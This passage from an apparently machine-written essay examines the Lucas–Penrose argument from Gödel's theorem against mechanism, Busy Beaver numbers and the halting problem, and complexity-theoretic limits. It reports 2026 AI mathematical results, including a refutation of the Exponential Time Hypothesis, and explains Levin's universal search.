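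The best-known argument for this view relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, and most of the dispute is about one step in the argument.

### Gödel's theorem, told with programs

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a program can check whether any text is a proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved. For a system F, his example amounts to "this statement has no proof in F".

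The argument is easier to follow with programs. Given a system F, we can write a program C that goes through all possible texts, shortest first, and checks whether each is a proof in F of the statement "C never halts". C halts if it finds such a proof and otherwise searches forever.

If F proves "C never halts", then C finds the proof and halts. In that case F can also prove that C halts, by writing out C's finite run step by step, so F is inconsistent. A consistent F therefore can't prove "C never halts". The statement is still true, because C halts only if it finds such a proof.

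The reasoning in the last paragraph is simple enough for F to carry out. F can therefore prove the statement "if F is consistent, then C never halts". If F could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that C never halts, which a consistent F cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that this refutes mechanism, the view that minds are machines. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

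1. A machine has a definite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions. We can write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of proof. The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel statement, which the machine cannot produce as true.
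3. We can follow Gödel's proof and see that the statement is true.
4. So we can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of a mind.

Lucas could have used Turing's theorem, which is easier to prove and applies to machines directly. In his retrospect *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) explained that Gödel's theorem gave him more, because it raises the question of truth as well as the question of what a machine can produce.

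A mechanist may add the missing statement to the machine's axioms, but the result is a new machine with a Gödel statement of its own. The mechanist may then build in a routine that keeps adding Gödel statements forever. That routine is also a definite rule, so the enlarged machine has a Gödel statement too. Lucas compared the debate to a game in which the mechanist first names a particular machine and Lucas then looks for something it cannot do. He argued that one difference, however trivial, is enough to show that a mind is not that machine. He didn't claim that minds are better than machines overall.

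### Knowing that one is consistent

The dispute is over step 3. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that Gödel's proof shows the statement is true *if F is consistent*, and that F can prove this conditional itself. To outdo the machine, Lucas has to know that F is consistent, and F is supposed to describe his own mathematical reasoning.

Logicians have good reasons to trust some systems. For example, Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1936 that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, using a principle from outside them. But a program can use that principle too. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also points out that although we can argue from outside arithmetic that it is consistent, it isn't clear that we can do the same for ourselves.

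In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf added that the program describing a person might be too complicated for that person to understand. Lucas answered that colleagues and computers could help to find the program's Gödel statement. They could, because a short routine can write out the Gödel statement of any system it is given. But the statement is true only if the system is consistent, and the routine doesn't check that. If someone handed Lucas a billion lines of code and told him that they described him, he could quickly produce the statement but wouldn't know whether it was true.

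Putnam also suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. The theorem doesn't apply to these, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system can prove its own Gödel statement. Lucas replied that our inconsistencies "are mistakes rather than set policies". In his view, we withdraw a contradiction when we notice it, and we don't believe just anything, whereas an inconsistent machine would produce every statement.

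He also considered a machine that hides its inconsistency by rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs. He thought it too arbitrary to be a model of a mind, since it would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another merely to avoid a contradiction.

But our reasoning could contain a contradiction that nobody has found. Lucas's own example is naive set theory, which seemed like common sense until logicians found it inconsistent. He concluded that we have to assume our own consistency if we are to think at all. Perhaps we do, but his argument requires that we actually are consistent and know it, which doesn't follow from our having to assume it.

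C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 that people face similar limits. His example was the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he doesn't, it is true, and everyone except Lucas can say so. Nobody concludes from this that other people have a power of reasoning that Lucas lacks.

### Turing's replies

Turing had answered the argument before Lucas published it. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). The theorems limit programs that never give a wrong answer. Human mathematicians give wrong answers while they try out new methods, and Turing thought it only fair to let machines do the same.

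A small program, GUESS, shows how much this freedom changes. For every program p, GUESS begins by accepting the claim that p never halts. It then runs all programs a little at a time, and when one halts, it withdraws the claim about that program. It eventually withdraws every false claim and keeps every true one, including, for every consistent F, the claim that C never halts. Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold both studied such trial-and-error procedures in 1965. GUESS doesn't solve the halting problem, because it never shows which of its remaining claims are final. It also accepts claims without reasons, which a good mathematician would not do.

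Lucas held that a fallible machine that corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's results. GUESS is a counterexample, at least for claims that a given program never halts. No program can list the claims that GUESS will keep forever, so no formal system has exactly those claims as its theorems.

By 1950 Turing had a second answer. The theorems show that any particular machine has limits, but people had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has none. Turing admitted that we feel superior when we know a machine must get a question wrong, but he pointed out that we have beaten only that machine and another may get the question right. Lucas replied that he needs only to beat whichever machine a mechanist names. He is right about that, but he can be sure of winning only against machines he knows to be consistent.

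### Penrose's two versions

Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist, revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He supposed that one program contains all the methods mathematicians use to recognise that a program will never halt. A construction like that of C then yields a program that we can see will never halt, although the supposed program cannot establish this. Here too, we can see it only if we know that the supposed program is sound, meaning it proves only true statements.

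In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) Penrose tried to get round this with an argument by contradiction. Penrose (1996) restated it in reply to his critics, using "I am F" as shorthand for "F contains every method of mathematical proof that people can in principle use":

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Then F is sound, because I trust my methods of proof. F′, which is F with the added assertion "I am F", is sound too.
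3. So the Gödel statement of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that *if* I am F, this statement is true. F′ has all my methods and the assertion that I am F, so it can work this out as well.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so I am not F.

Unlike Lucas, Penrose doesn't have to examine F and find it consistent. He gets its soundness from the supposition that it describes him.

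David Chalmers thought that step 2 was the weakest, because being certain of one's own soundness leads to contradiction even for a mind that is not a program. An example is the sentence "I will never believe this sentence". If I came to believe it, it would be false, so if I know that I am sound, I know that I will never believe it. But then I know that the sentence is true, so I believe it.

Penrose answered that he needs soundness only for claims that a particular program never halts, and the troublesome sentence is not one of those. He described an imaginary believer that accepts such a claim exactly when it is true, and pointed out that it could trust itself without contradiction. This believer could not be a program, because no program can list all the true claims of this kind and no false ones. But GUESS is a program, and it eventually arrives at the same beliefs.

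In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), the philosopher Peter Koellner examined the rest of the argument with all its assumptions made explicit. He found that it needs a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth itself, which is where paradoxes like the one above arise. He built a natural system with such a notion, and Penrose's conclusion does not follow in it.

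Working mathematicians are not obviously sound either. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Drew McDermott cited Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose distinguished such correctable slips from truths that mathematicians see as "unassailable". McDermott found the distinction too vague, since Kempe's readers presumably thought his proof unassailable until 1890.

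Penrose inferred from his argument that physics must contain processes that no computer can simulate, and that the brain uses them. He proposed that quantum effects in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, give rise to consciousness. Stanley Klein objected that brains are too warm and their proteins too floppy for such effects to be easy to find. Without the argument from Gödel's theorem, there is little reason to believe the proposal.

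### What Gödel concluded

Gödel claimed less than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever settle, or both.

*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) presents the reasoning using three sets of statements: T, the true ones; K, those that an idealised human mind could prove; and F, the theorems of some formal system. Suppose that everything in K is true and that F = K. By Gödel's theorem, some true statement is not in F, so it is not in K. Its negation is not in K either, because the negation is false. The idealised human mind can therefore neither prove nor refute that statement.

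If some formal system proves exactly the mathematical theorems that people can prove, people could never prove that all its theorems are true. Such a proof would let them prove the system's consistency, which the system itself cannot prove. In Gödel's view, people might then mistake their failure to understand themselves for an unlimited power of insight.

Gödel believed that minds surpass machines and that no problem is beyond human reason, but he did not think he had proved either. He expected that a proof would require solving the paradoxes about truth. Koellner explains why Lucas's argument is not a proof that minds surpass machines. Koellner grants the human mind extravagant powers, including knowledge of every truth of pure logic, most of which are too long for anyone to read. But results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that even these assumptions do not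 imply that the mind surpasses every machine.

A person proves only finitely many theorems in a lifetime, and some program prints exactly that list, so no actual person proves more than every program can. Lucas replied that he meant what a person *could* do, but it is hard to say what a person with unlimited time and memory could do. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020), in *Are people smarter than machines?*, argue that the question of whether machines can emulate human abilities is not well defined.

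*The Lucas-Penrose Thesis* (Sarma, 2006) quotes a review of Penrose by the computer scientist Daryl McCullough. McCullough agreed with Penrose that we cannot formalise our own reasoning and be certain that the result is sound. But he saw this as a limit on anyone's ability to reason about their own reasoning, so it doesn't give people an advantage over computers.

### The Busy Beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó described a simple sequence of numbers that can be used to test both people and programs. It is defined using all Turing machines with n working states and two symbols, 0 and 1, each started on a tape full of 0s. Some of these machines run forever. BB(n), the nth Busy Beaver number, is the largest number of moves any of the others makes before halting.

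There are 20,736 possible tables with two working states. This one runs the longest of those that halt:

| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | right | halt |

In the record of its run below, the state's name again stands just before the scanned cell, and H marks the halt.

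| Moves made | Tape and state |
|---|---|
| 0 | `A 0` |
| 1 | `1 B 0` |
| 2 | `A 1 1` |
| 3 | `B 0 1 1` |
| 4 | `A 0 1 1 1` |
| 5 | `1 B 1 1 1` |
| 6 | `1 1 H 1 1` |

So BB(2) is 6. BB(1) is 1, BB(3) is 21 and BB(4) is 107.

No program computes BB(n) for every n. If one did, we could solve the halting problem by running any n-state machine for BB(n) moves, because a machine still running after that will never stop. Yet for each single n, a trivial program prints the right number. Turing described a similar case in 1936, a sequence for which we might be able to calculate any given number of digits, "but not by a uniform process". He wrote that at some point an essentially new method would be needed to get more digits. Copeland, in *The Mathematical Objection*, reads this as Turing imagining mathematicians who invent new methods whenever they need them.

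The search for BB(5) went much like that. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 moves. Showing that this is the record required a proof that every five-state machine that runs longer never halts. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed this proof in 2024 using Coq, a program that checks proofs. The proof goes through 181,385,789 machines, which are enough to cover all the possible tables. Contributors wrote programs that recognise various kinds of endless behaviour, such as exact repetition and steadily growing patterns. These programs settled almost all the machines, and about a dozen needed individual proofs.

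BB(6), the value for six states, is larger than a tower of fifteen 10s in which each 10 is the exponent of the one below. Contributors also found a six-state machine, which they named Antihydra, that in effect starts with 8 and keeps adding half of the current number, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It halts only if the sequence so far ever contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as they seem to, this will almost certainly never happen. But when the contributors described the machine in 2024, nobody could prove that it never halts.

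For larger n the obstacle is Gödel's theorem. Mathematicians can reduce almost all their proofs to a set of axioms called ZFC. One can build a Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and halts only if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, this machine never halts, and ZFC can't prove that it never halts. If the machine has n states, ZFC therefore can't prove the value of BB(n), because it could then prove that the machine never halts by checking that it is still running after BB(n) moves. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built such a machine with 7,910 states in 2016. Johannes Riebel built one with 745 in 2023, and later versions have fewer than 650. The smallest possible number may be much lower.

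Mathematicians could go beyond ZFC by adopting stronger axioms that imply its consistency, but if they write the new axioms down, a program can use them too. Nobody knows whether people would keep finding the right new axioms forever. If an idealised mathematician could establish every Busy Beaver number, they could do what no program can. Otherwise, there is some BB(n) that no human proof will ever establish. These two possibilities are the halves of Gödel's disjunction, and the five values established in six decades give no reason to prefer the first.

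### Whether people know when programs halt

Popular writing often treats the halting problem as a limit on AI. *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, argues that Turing's result makes an all-powerful digital mind impossible and so refutes the idea of a technological singularity. Mind Matters, a website sceptical of AI, introduced an excerpt by the programmer Ewert (2024, *Programmer*) with the claim that no computer knows when another will halt, "though humans do".

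Programs routinely predict whether other programs halt, and people often can't. The theorem rules out only a single program that is right in every case. To place AI below people, one would have to show that people, or some person, can be right in every case, but no one who has tried has worked out whether Antihydra halts, and the same is true of many other programs. An earlier article on the same website, Mind Matters (2021), concedes that there are many problems its author cannot solve, so he could not tell whether a search for their solutions would ever stop.

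He still suspects that people are better at this than algorithms, because programmers routinely write complicated software that has to halt, even though formal proofs of halting are difficult. But programmers choose what they write, and they mostly use loops whose end is easy to see, such as a loop that goes once through a list. They also still release software that hangs. Programs can prove that many ordinary loops end, and Microsoft used such a program to check device drivers in the 2000s.

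No machine can know everything, as InternetUA's article says. But a system could outdo people at everything they can do and still be unable to solve the halting problem.

### Mathematics found by AI in 2026

Some people who cite Gödel suspect more broadly that machines can follow proofs but lack the insight to discover them. The results of 2026 make this view very hard to maintain. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of a certain function, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out.

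On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its language model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had tried to solve for decades. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a kind of well-behaved transformation) on a space with infinitely many dimensions (a separable complex Hilbert space) maps some smaller closed subspace, other than the one containing only zero, into itself. The paper gives an operator that has no such subspace, a counterexample that had to be invented because no textbook contained it. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that month that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

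AI systems also make the mistakes that Turing expected of intelligent machines. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

None of this affects the argument from Gödel's theorem. A program that lists all texts in order and keeps those that are proofs from the usual axioms, ZFC, will eventually reach every theorem of ZFC. So a machine that proves a theorem from these axioms has not gone beyond a formal system, even if the theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. The same is true of people, whose proofs almost all follow from the same axioms. Lucas expected machines to outperform people in many respects, and claimed only that there would always be one thing machines could not do.

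The list of all texts is impractical to search, though. With a hundred possible characters, there are about 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ texts of fifteen thousand characters, roughly the length of a five-page paper, and a person or program looking for a proof has to ignore nearly all of them. Some programs have "mathematical insight" in the sense of being able to choose promising places to search, but nobody has shown that people or programs have it in the sense of being certain that their own reasoning is sound.

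Rapaport argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of human thought is not computable, and that no such argument has won general acceptance.

### Coping with a world that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), start from everyday life instead of logic. The weather, a crowd and a conversation are complex systems in which small errors grow, so that no computer can model them well enough to rely on. People nevertheless get by among them. The philosopher Jonathan Simon defends the possibility of computational intelligence against them. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, puts their argument like this, with a model counting as adequate if its predictions are reliable enough for the purpose:

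1. Some complex systems have no adequate computational model.
2. We cope.
3. If our brains are computers, we cope only if we have adequate models of some of these systems, namely those in our surroundings.
4. So our brains are not computers.

Landgrebe and Smith propose that we are dynamically coupled to our surroundings, in place of computation. The standard illustration of coupling is James Watt's governor for steam engines. As the engine speeds up, two weights on a spinning shaft swing outwards and close the steam valve. As it slows, they fall and open the valve. The governor keeps the speed steady without calculating anything.

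Simon grants the first premise for the sake of argument but objects that "cope" is ambiguous. If coping means doing as well as someone with adequate models would do, then people don't cope, since they fail to foresee storms, financial crashes and their friends' reactions. If coping means just getting by, then a computer doesn't need adequate models to do it, because rougher computations are useful too. For example, a fielder can catch a ball by running so that it seems to rise at a steady rate, without working out where it will land. A robot with a camera and a short program could use the same rule. Similarly, a sensor and a chip do the governor's job of controlling speed in a modern engine.

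Landgrebe and Smith's second argument is that no computer can emulate the brain, because the brain is one of the systems that no computer can model. Simon distinguishes emulating one particular brain from emulating a brain of that general kind. Predicting exactly what a particular brain will do may be impossible, but that brain could still be a computer. Emulating the general kind takes much less accuracy, as in Turing's example of the differential analyser.

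Simon regards this argument as independent of Lucas's. People might cope by computing or without computing, whether or not they can see the truth of every Gödel statement.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

In *Turing's Mistake*, Peter Denning also starts from ordinary competence. He thinks most of it rests on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words or symbols. The publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five areas: common sense, everyday dealings with people and things, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and social and historical culture. A virtuoso violinist, for instance, can't tell a pupil how to produce a beautiful tone.

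Denning's main evidence is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a database of facts. After forty years it held 25 million entries, and Denning observes that these were still not enough to make expert systems perform like experts. He calls the obstacle the representation problem. A computer can process only what has been encoded in some physical form, and he argues that tacit knowledge resists encoding.

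Cyc does show that people cannot write down what they know fast enough, or perhaps at all. But a machine can acquire knowledge that nobody has written down. Language models learned to tell tactful sentences from rude ones by training on examples, although no programmer could have stated the rule. Denning accepts something close to this, since he expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own that people will be unable to read. A violinist's skill must also have some physical form in nerves and muscles, unless it isn't physical at all. Denning says we have no idea what to measure to find it, but our ignorance doesn't prove that the skill can't be encoded.

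He also predicts that language models will never produce conversation indistinguishable from a person's, but in short tests they already have. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a persona, took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. A longer test with expert interrogators would be harder to pass.

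His argument about bodies is stronger. A model that has only read about the violin can't play one, and a robot that can may feel nothing while it plays. In *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?*, a review of the book, Sandle (2026) says the book's central question is which parts of human intelligence we should not mistake for computation. The feeling of playing is a good candidate, but whether a robot can play well is a separate question, which engineers can answer by building one.

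## How limits of time, memory and data change the question

Lucas and Penrose looked for something that people can do and no program could do, however long it ran. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks this search is hopeless if programs have unlimited time. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), he pointed out that two people exchange only a limited number of bits before each is convinced that the other has a mind. A finite table, like Block's, could hold suitable replies for every such conversation, so no theorem about what is computable can show that a program must fail the Turing test.

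Aaronson suggested that Penrose could instead have claimed that any program able to pass the test needs time, memory or program text that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. If so, no computer that fits in the observable universe could simulate a brain, even though some Turing machine could. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this claim, and sees little hope of proving it with present mathematics even if it is true. But the table refutes only Penrose's own claim, not this one.

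### Polynomial and exponential growth

Complexity theory studies how the time or memory a problem requires grows with the input size n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, while trying every combination of n yes-or-no choices takes 2ⁿ tries.

With 100 yes-or-no choices there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ of them every second would need 1.27 × 10¹² seconds, which is about 40,000 years. A machine a thousand times faster would finish in about 40 years, but ten more choices would bring the time back to about 40,000 years, because they multiply the number of combinations by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

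Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. By this definition, an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is efficient and one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is not, although the second would be much faster in practice. Aaronson defends the definition because such cases rarely come up and because it hardly depends on the details of the machine. Changing the encoding or giving a Turing machine another tape can change the number of steps, but it almost never turns polynomial growth into exponential growth.

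### P and NP

P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, whether or not it can find one that quickly.

The standard example in NP is 3-SAT. The input is a formula such as

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (not x or y or not z)

and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every bracket true. Here x true, y false and z false will do. Even for a formula with 100 variables and 400 brackets, checking an assignment takes at most 1,200 lookups. The obvious way to find one is to try all 2¹⁰⁰.

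Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Suppose Facebook's owner wants to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check whether 300 given users are all friends, but nobody knows a significantly faster way to find such a group than trying every possible group of 300.

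These two problems are NP-complete, which means that an efficient algorithm for either would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. The same is true of scheduling a salesman's tour and tens of thousands of other problems. The P versus NP problem is whether such an algorithm exists. Most complexity theorists believe that none does (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

Universality doesn't settle whether problems in NP can be solved quickly, because it concerns only what is computable, and every problem in NP is. Gödel explained why this matters for mathematics in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Turing had shown that no machine can decide whether an arbitrary formula has a proof, but a machine can decide whether it has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every text of that length. With n = 1,000 and two possible symbols, the search would take longer than the stars will last.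 Gödel asked whether some method needs only about n or n² steps. If so, he wrote, machines could replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. If any polynomial is allowed in place of n², his question is P versus NP.

### The extended Church-Turing thesis

The Church-Turing thesis concerns what an effective method can calculate, however long it takes. The *extended* Church-Turing thesis also covers speed and physical devices. It is the claim that a Turing machine that can toss coins can do whatever any realistic computer does, with at most a polynomial slowdown. If the computer takes t steps, the Turing machine takes at most about tᶜ, for some fixed number c.

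If the extended thesis is true of brains, Deutsch's argument from physics supports a stronger conclusion than he drew. A program that answers as well as a person would exist, and it would run in a reasonable time on a large enough computer. Aaronson estimates that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match what a brain does, and a single modern AI chip can carry out about that many.

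The extended thesis is probably false in general, because of quantum computers. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor an n-digit number in polynomial time, while the fastest known method for ordinary computers takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps. If engineers can build large quantum computers, and factoring is as hard for ordinary computers as it appears, then a Turing machine cannot simulate every physical computer with only a polynomial slowdown. But this would matter for reasoning only if brains did quantum computation, and there is little evidence that they do.

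Cognitive scientists also use limits on time as evidence about minds. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* sets out the Tractable Cognition thesis, which holds that people have only those mental capacities they can exercise in a realistic time with limited resources. A theory on which people always find the best of 2¹⁰⁰ plans must therefore be wrong about what people do. Perhaps they settle for a good plan, or meet only problems whose structure makes the best plan easy to find.

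### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

If P ≠ NP, 3-SAT needs more steps than any polynomial, but the number could be 2ⁿ or far smaller. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that for some fixed c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. Under a stronger version, SETH, the time needed approaches 2ⁿ as the brackets in the formulas get longer.

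The evidence for ETH was that people had tried hard to find a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, without success. By 2026 the best algorithms took about 1.307ⁿ steps, far fewer than 2ⁿ. At that rate 100 variables need only about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, but 259 variables need about 2¹⁰⁰, as many as 100 variables need at 2ⁿ. Timon Hertli had reached a base of 1.307 in 2011, and over the next fifteen years researchers lowered the base by less than 0.0001.

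In October 2026 AI systems proved that ETH is false. OpenAI announced its proof on the 26th, and Anthropic posted another the next day in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input, while producing 14 million tokens. Both companies' algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which is harder than deciding whether any exist. The proof checker Lean has verified versions of both proofs.

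Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a polynomial factor, it is

2 to the power of (c × n × log log n / √(log n))

where c is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed share of n, which is what ETH ruled out. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it takes these values:

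| Number of variables, n | log log n / √(log n) |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 1 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 0.75 |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 0.5 |
| 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ | 0.0625 |

Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the settings given in the paper that makes the claim, that the algorithm saves no time on formulas with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the brackets), because it tries every assignment. No computer could store a formula large enough to reach that threshold, since the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

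The algorithm therefore has no practical use. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of it will beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind the programs that engineers use for such formulas. These programs guess a value for a variable and follow the consequences. When they reach a contradiction, they add a clause that records its cause, so they don't repeat that combination of guesses. They often solve industrial formulas with millions of variables, though for each program someone can construct small formulas that defeat it.

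### Which hardness claims lost support

Researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems are hard. These arguments are still valid, but their premise is false. Among the conclusions that lost their support are these:

- To find k people who all know one another among n, one can do little better than to try every group of k, which takes about nᵏ steps. This rested on ETH.
- Finding two perpendicular vectors in a list of n takes about n² steps, as comparing every pair does. This rested on SETH.
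- Finding the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one text into another takes time that grows about as the square of their length. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk derived this from SETH in 2015.

Fortnow warns that the failure of ETH and SETH doesn't make such conclusions false. The new algorithms also don't help with some well-known problems in NP. The best known algorithm for planning a tour of n cities still takes about 2ⁿ steps. Translating the problem into 3-SAT doesn't help because the translation needs too many variables. If it uses one variable for each pairing of a city with a place in the tour, 100 cities need 10,000 variables. Even a 3-SAT algorithm whose running time was 2 to the power of only a tenth of the number of variables would then take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, compared with about 2¹⁰⁰ for the direct method.

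Other conjectures never depended on ETH. One is about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given whole numbers add up to zero. A known algorithm takes about n² steps, and most researchers think none is substantially faster. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints an unpublished note from two years earlier on why people believe this, mainly because many have looked for a faster algorithm and failed. For P ≠ NP, the note adds a reason, described there as more convincing, which is that an efficient algorithm for satisfiability would also solve every other problem in NP efficiently.

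People's failed searches for faster algorithms strongly supported ETH, which was false, so such failures deserve less weight as evidence than they had before October 2026. This slightly weakens the case for P ≠ NP too, but the new algorithms are far from showing that P = NP. Fortnow explains that a 3-SAT algorithm would have to be far faster than the new ones before it gave a subexponential algorithm for every problem in NP. Its running time would have to be 2 to the power of an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed root of n.

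P versus NP is still open. In his December post, Fortnow wrote that he expects P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he thinks researchers have no good approach. A reader replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, and that few people would be so confident about what centuries of research could not achieve. Fortnow's own record supports the reader's point, since he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine that AI models would be finding proofs within five years.

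### Worst cases and the cases people meet

All of these results are about the worst case. An algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time only if it does so for *every* formula, so a problem can be hard in this sense even if almost every example people care about is easy. Fortnow notes that an algorithm showing P = NP might be too slow to use, and that programs can work well on the problems people actually have even if P ≠ NP.

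*Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) examines the argument that mathematics is inherently difficult for machines because finding proofs is hard in the worst case. It accepts the theorems behind this argument but questions their relevance if the proofs that people want are much easier to find than the worst ones. It suggests that an automated method that settled a longstanding open question would be evidence that they are easier. In 2026 AI systems settled several such questions, including the Riemann hypothesis. This did not require a proof that P = NP, because a theorem that interests mathematicians is not an arbitrary string of symbols.

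### What it costs to find the program

Complexity theorists usually study how long the best program for a problem takes to run, and leave out the work of finding it. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with the idea that finding a program and running it could take very different amounts of resources. There might be an efficient program that passes the Turing test but takes exponential resources to find. A computer could then simulate a brain, but people might never be able to write the program.

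The simplest way to find a program of L bits is to try all 2ᴸ strings of that length. Turing guessed that a machine would need up to about 10⁹ bits of storage to play the imitation game, and if the program took up all of that, there would be 2^(10⁹) strings to try. Running them one at a time would also fail, because the search would get stuck on the first program that never halts.

In 1973 Leonid Levin, a Soviet mathematician, described a search that avoids this trap. It works for any problem whose solutions a computer can check, and goes in rounds:

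1. In round i, take every program of at most i bits. Run a program of length l for 2^(i − l) steps, so that each extra bit of length halves its time.
2. Whenever a program prints a proposed solution, check it, and count the check as part of the program's time.
3. If a solution is right, stop. Otherwise go on to round i + 1, with twice as much time for every program.

If no program is the beginning of another, round i takes at most 2ⁱ steps in all. Now suppose that the best program for the problem has l bits and takes t steps, including the check. It gets t steps by round l + log₂ t, rounded up. The whole search therefore takes fewer than

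4 × 2ˡ × t

steps, ignoring the cost of switching between programs. Levin's search is as fast as the best program except for a factor that doubles with each bit of that program's length. Nobody has to know which program is best, or prove anything about it.

For a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps, the limit is about 4 billion steps, which a laptop can run in seconds. For a one-kilobyte program, which is short, the factor is about 10²⁴⁰⁸.

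The factor does not depend on the size of the input. So if P = NP, some program finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, and Levin's search does too. Computer scientists would then already have an algorithm that is efficient by the textbook definition but too slow for anyone to use.

Levin's search gives each program a share of the time that depends only on its length. The time can be divided in any other way, and the slowdown is one divided by the share that the right program gets. A method that gave the right kilobyte program a millionth of the time would slow the search by a factor of a million rather than 10²⁴⁰⁸, so finding a program is very slow mainly for someone who has no idea which programs are likely to work. An experienced programmer does something similar by trying the most likely designs first. So does a system like Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model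 proposes programs and other software scores them.

Levin's search also needs a way to check answers. A computer can check a proof or a chess mate, but it has no test for the wisest advice, so the search cannot find the program that gives it.

### Universal learners that nobody can run

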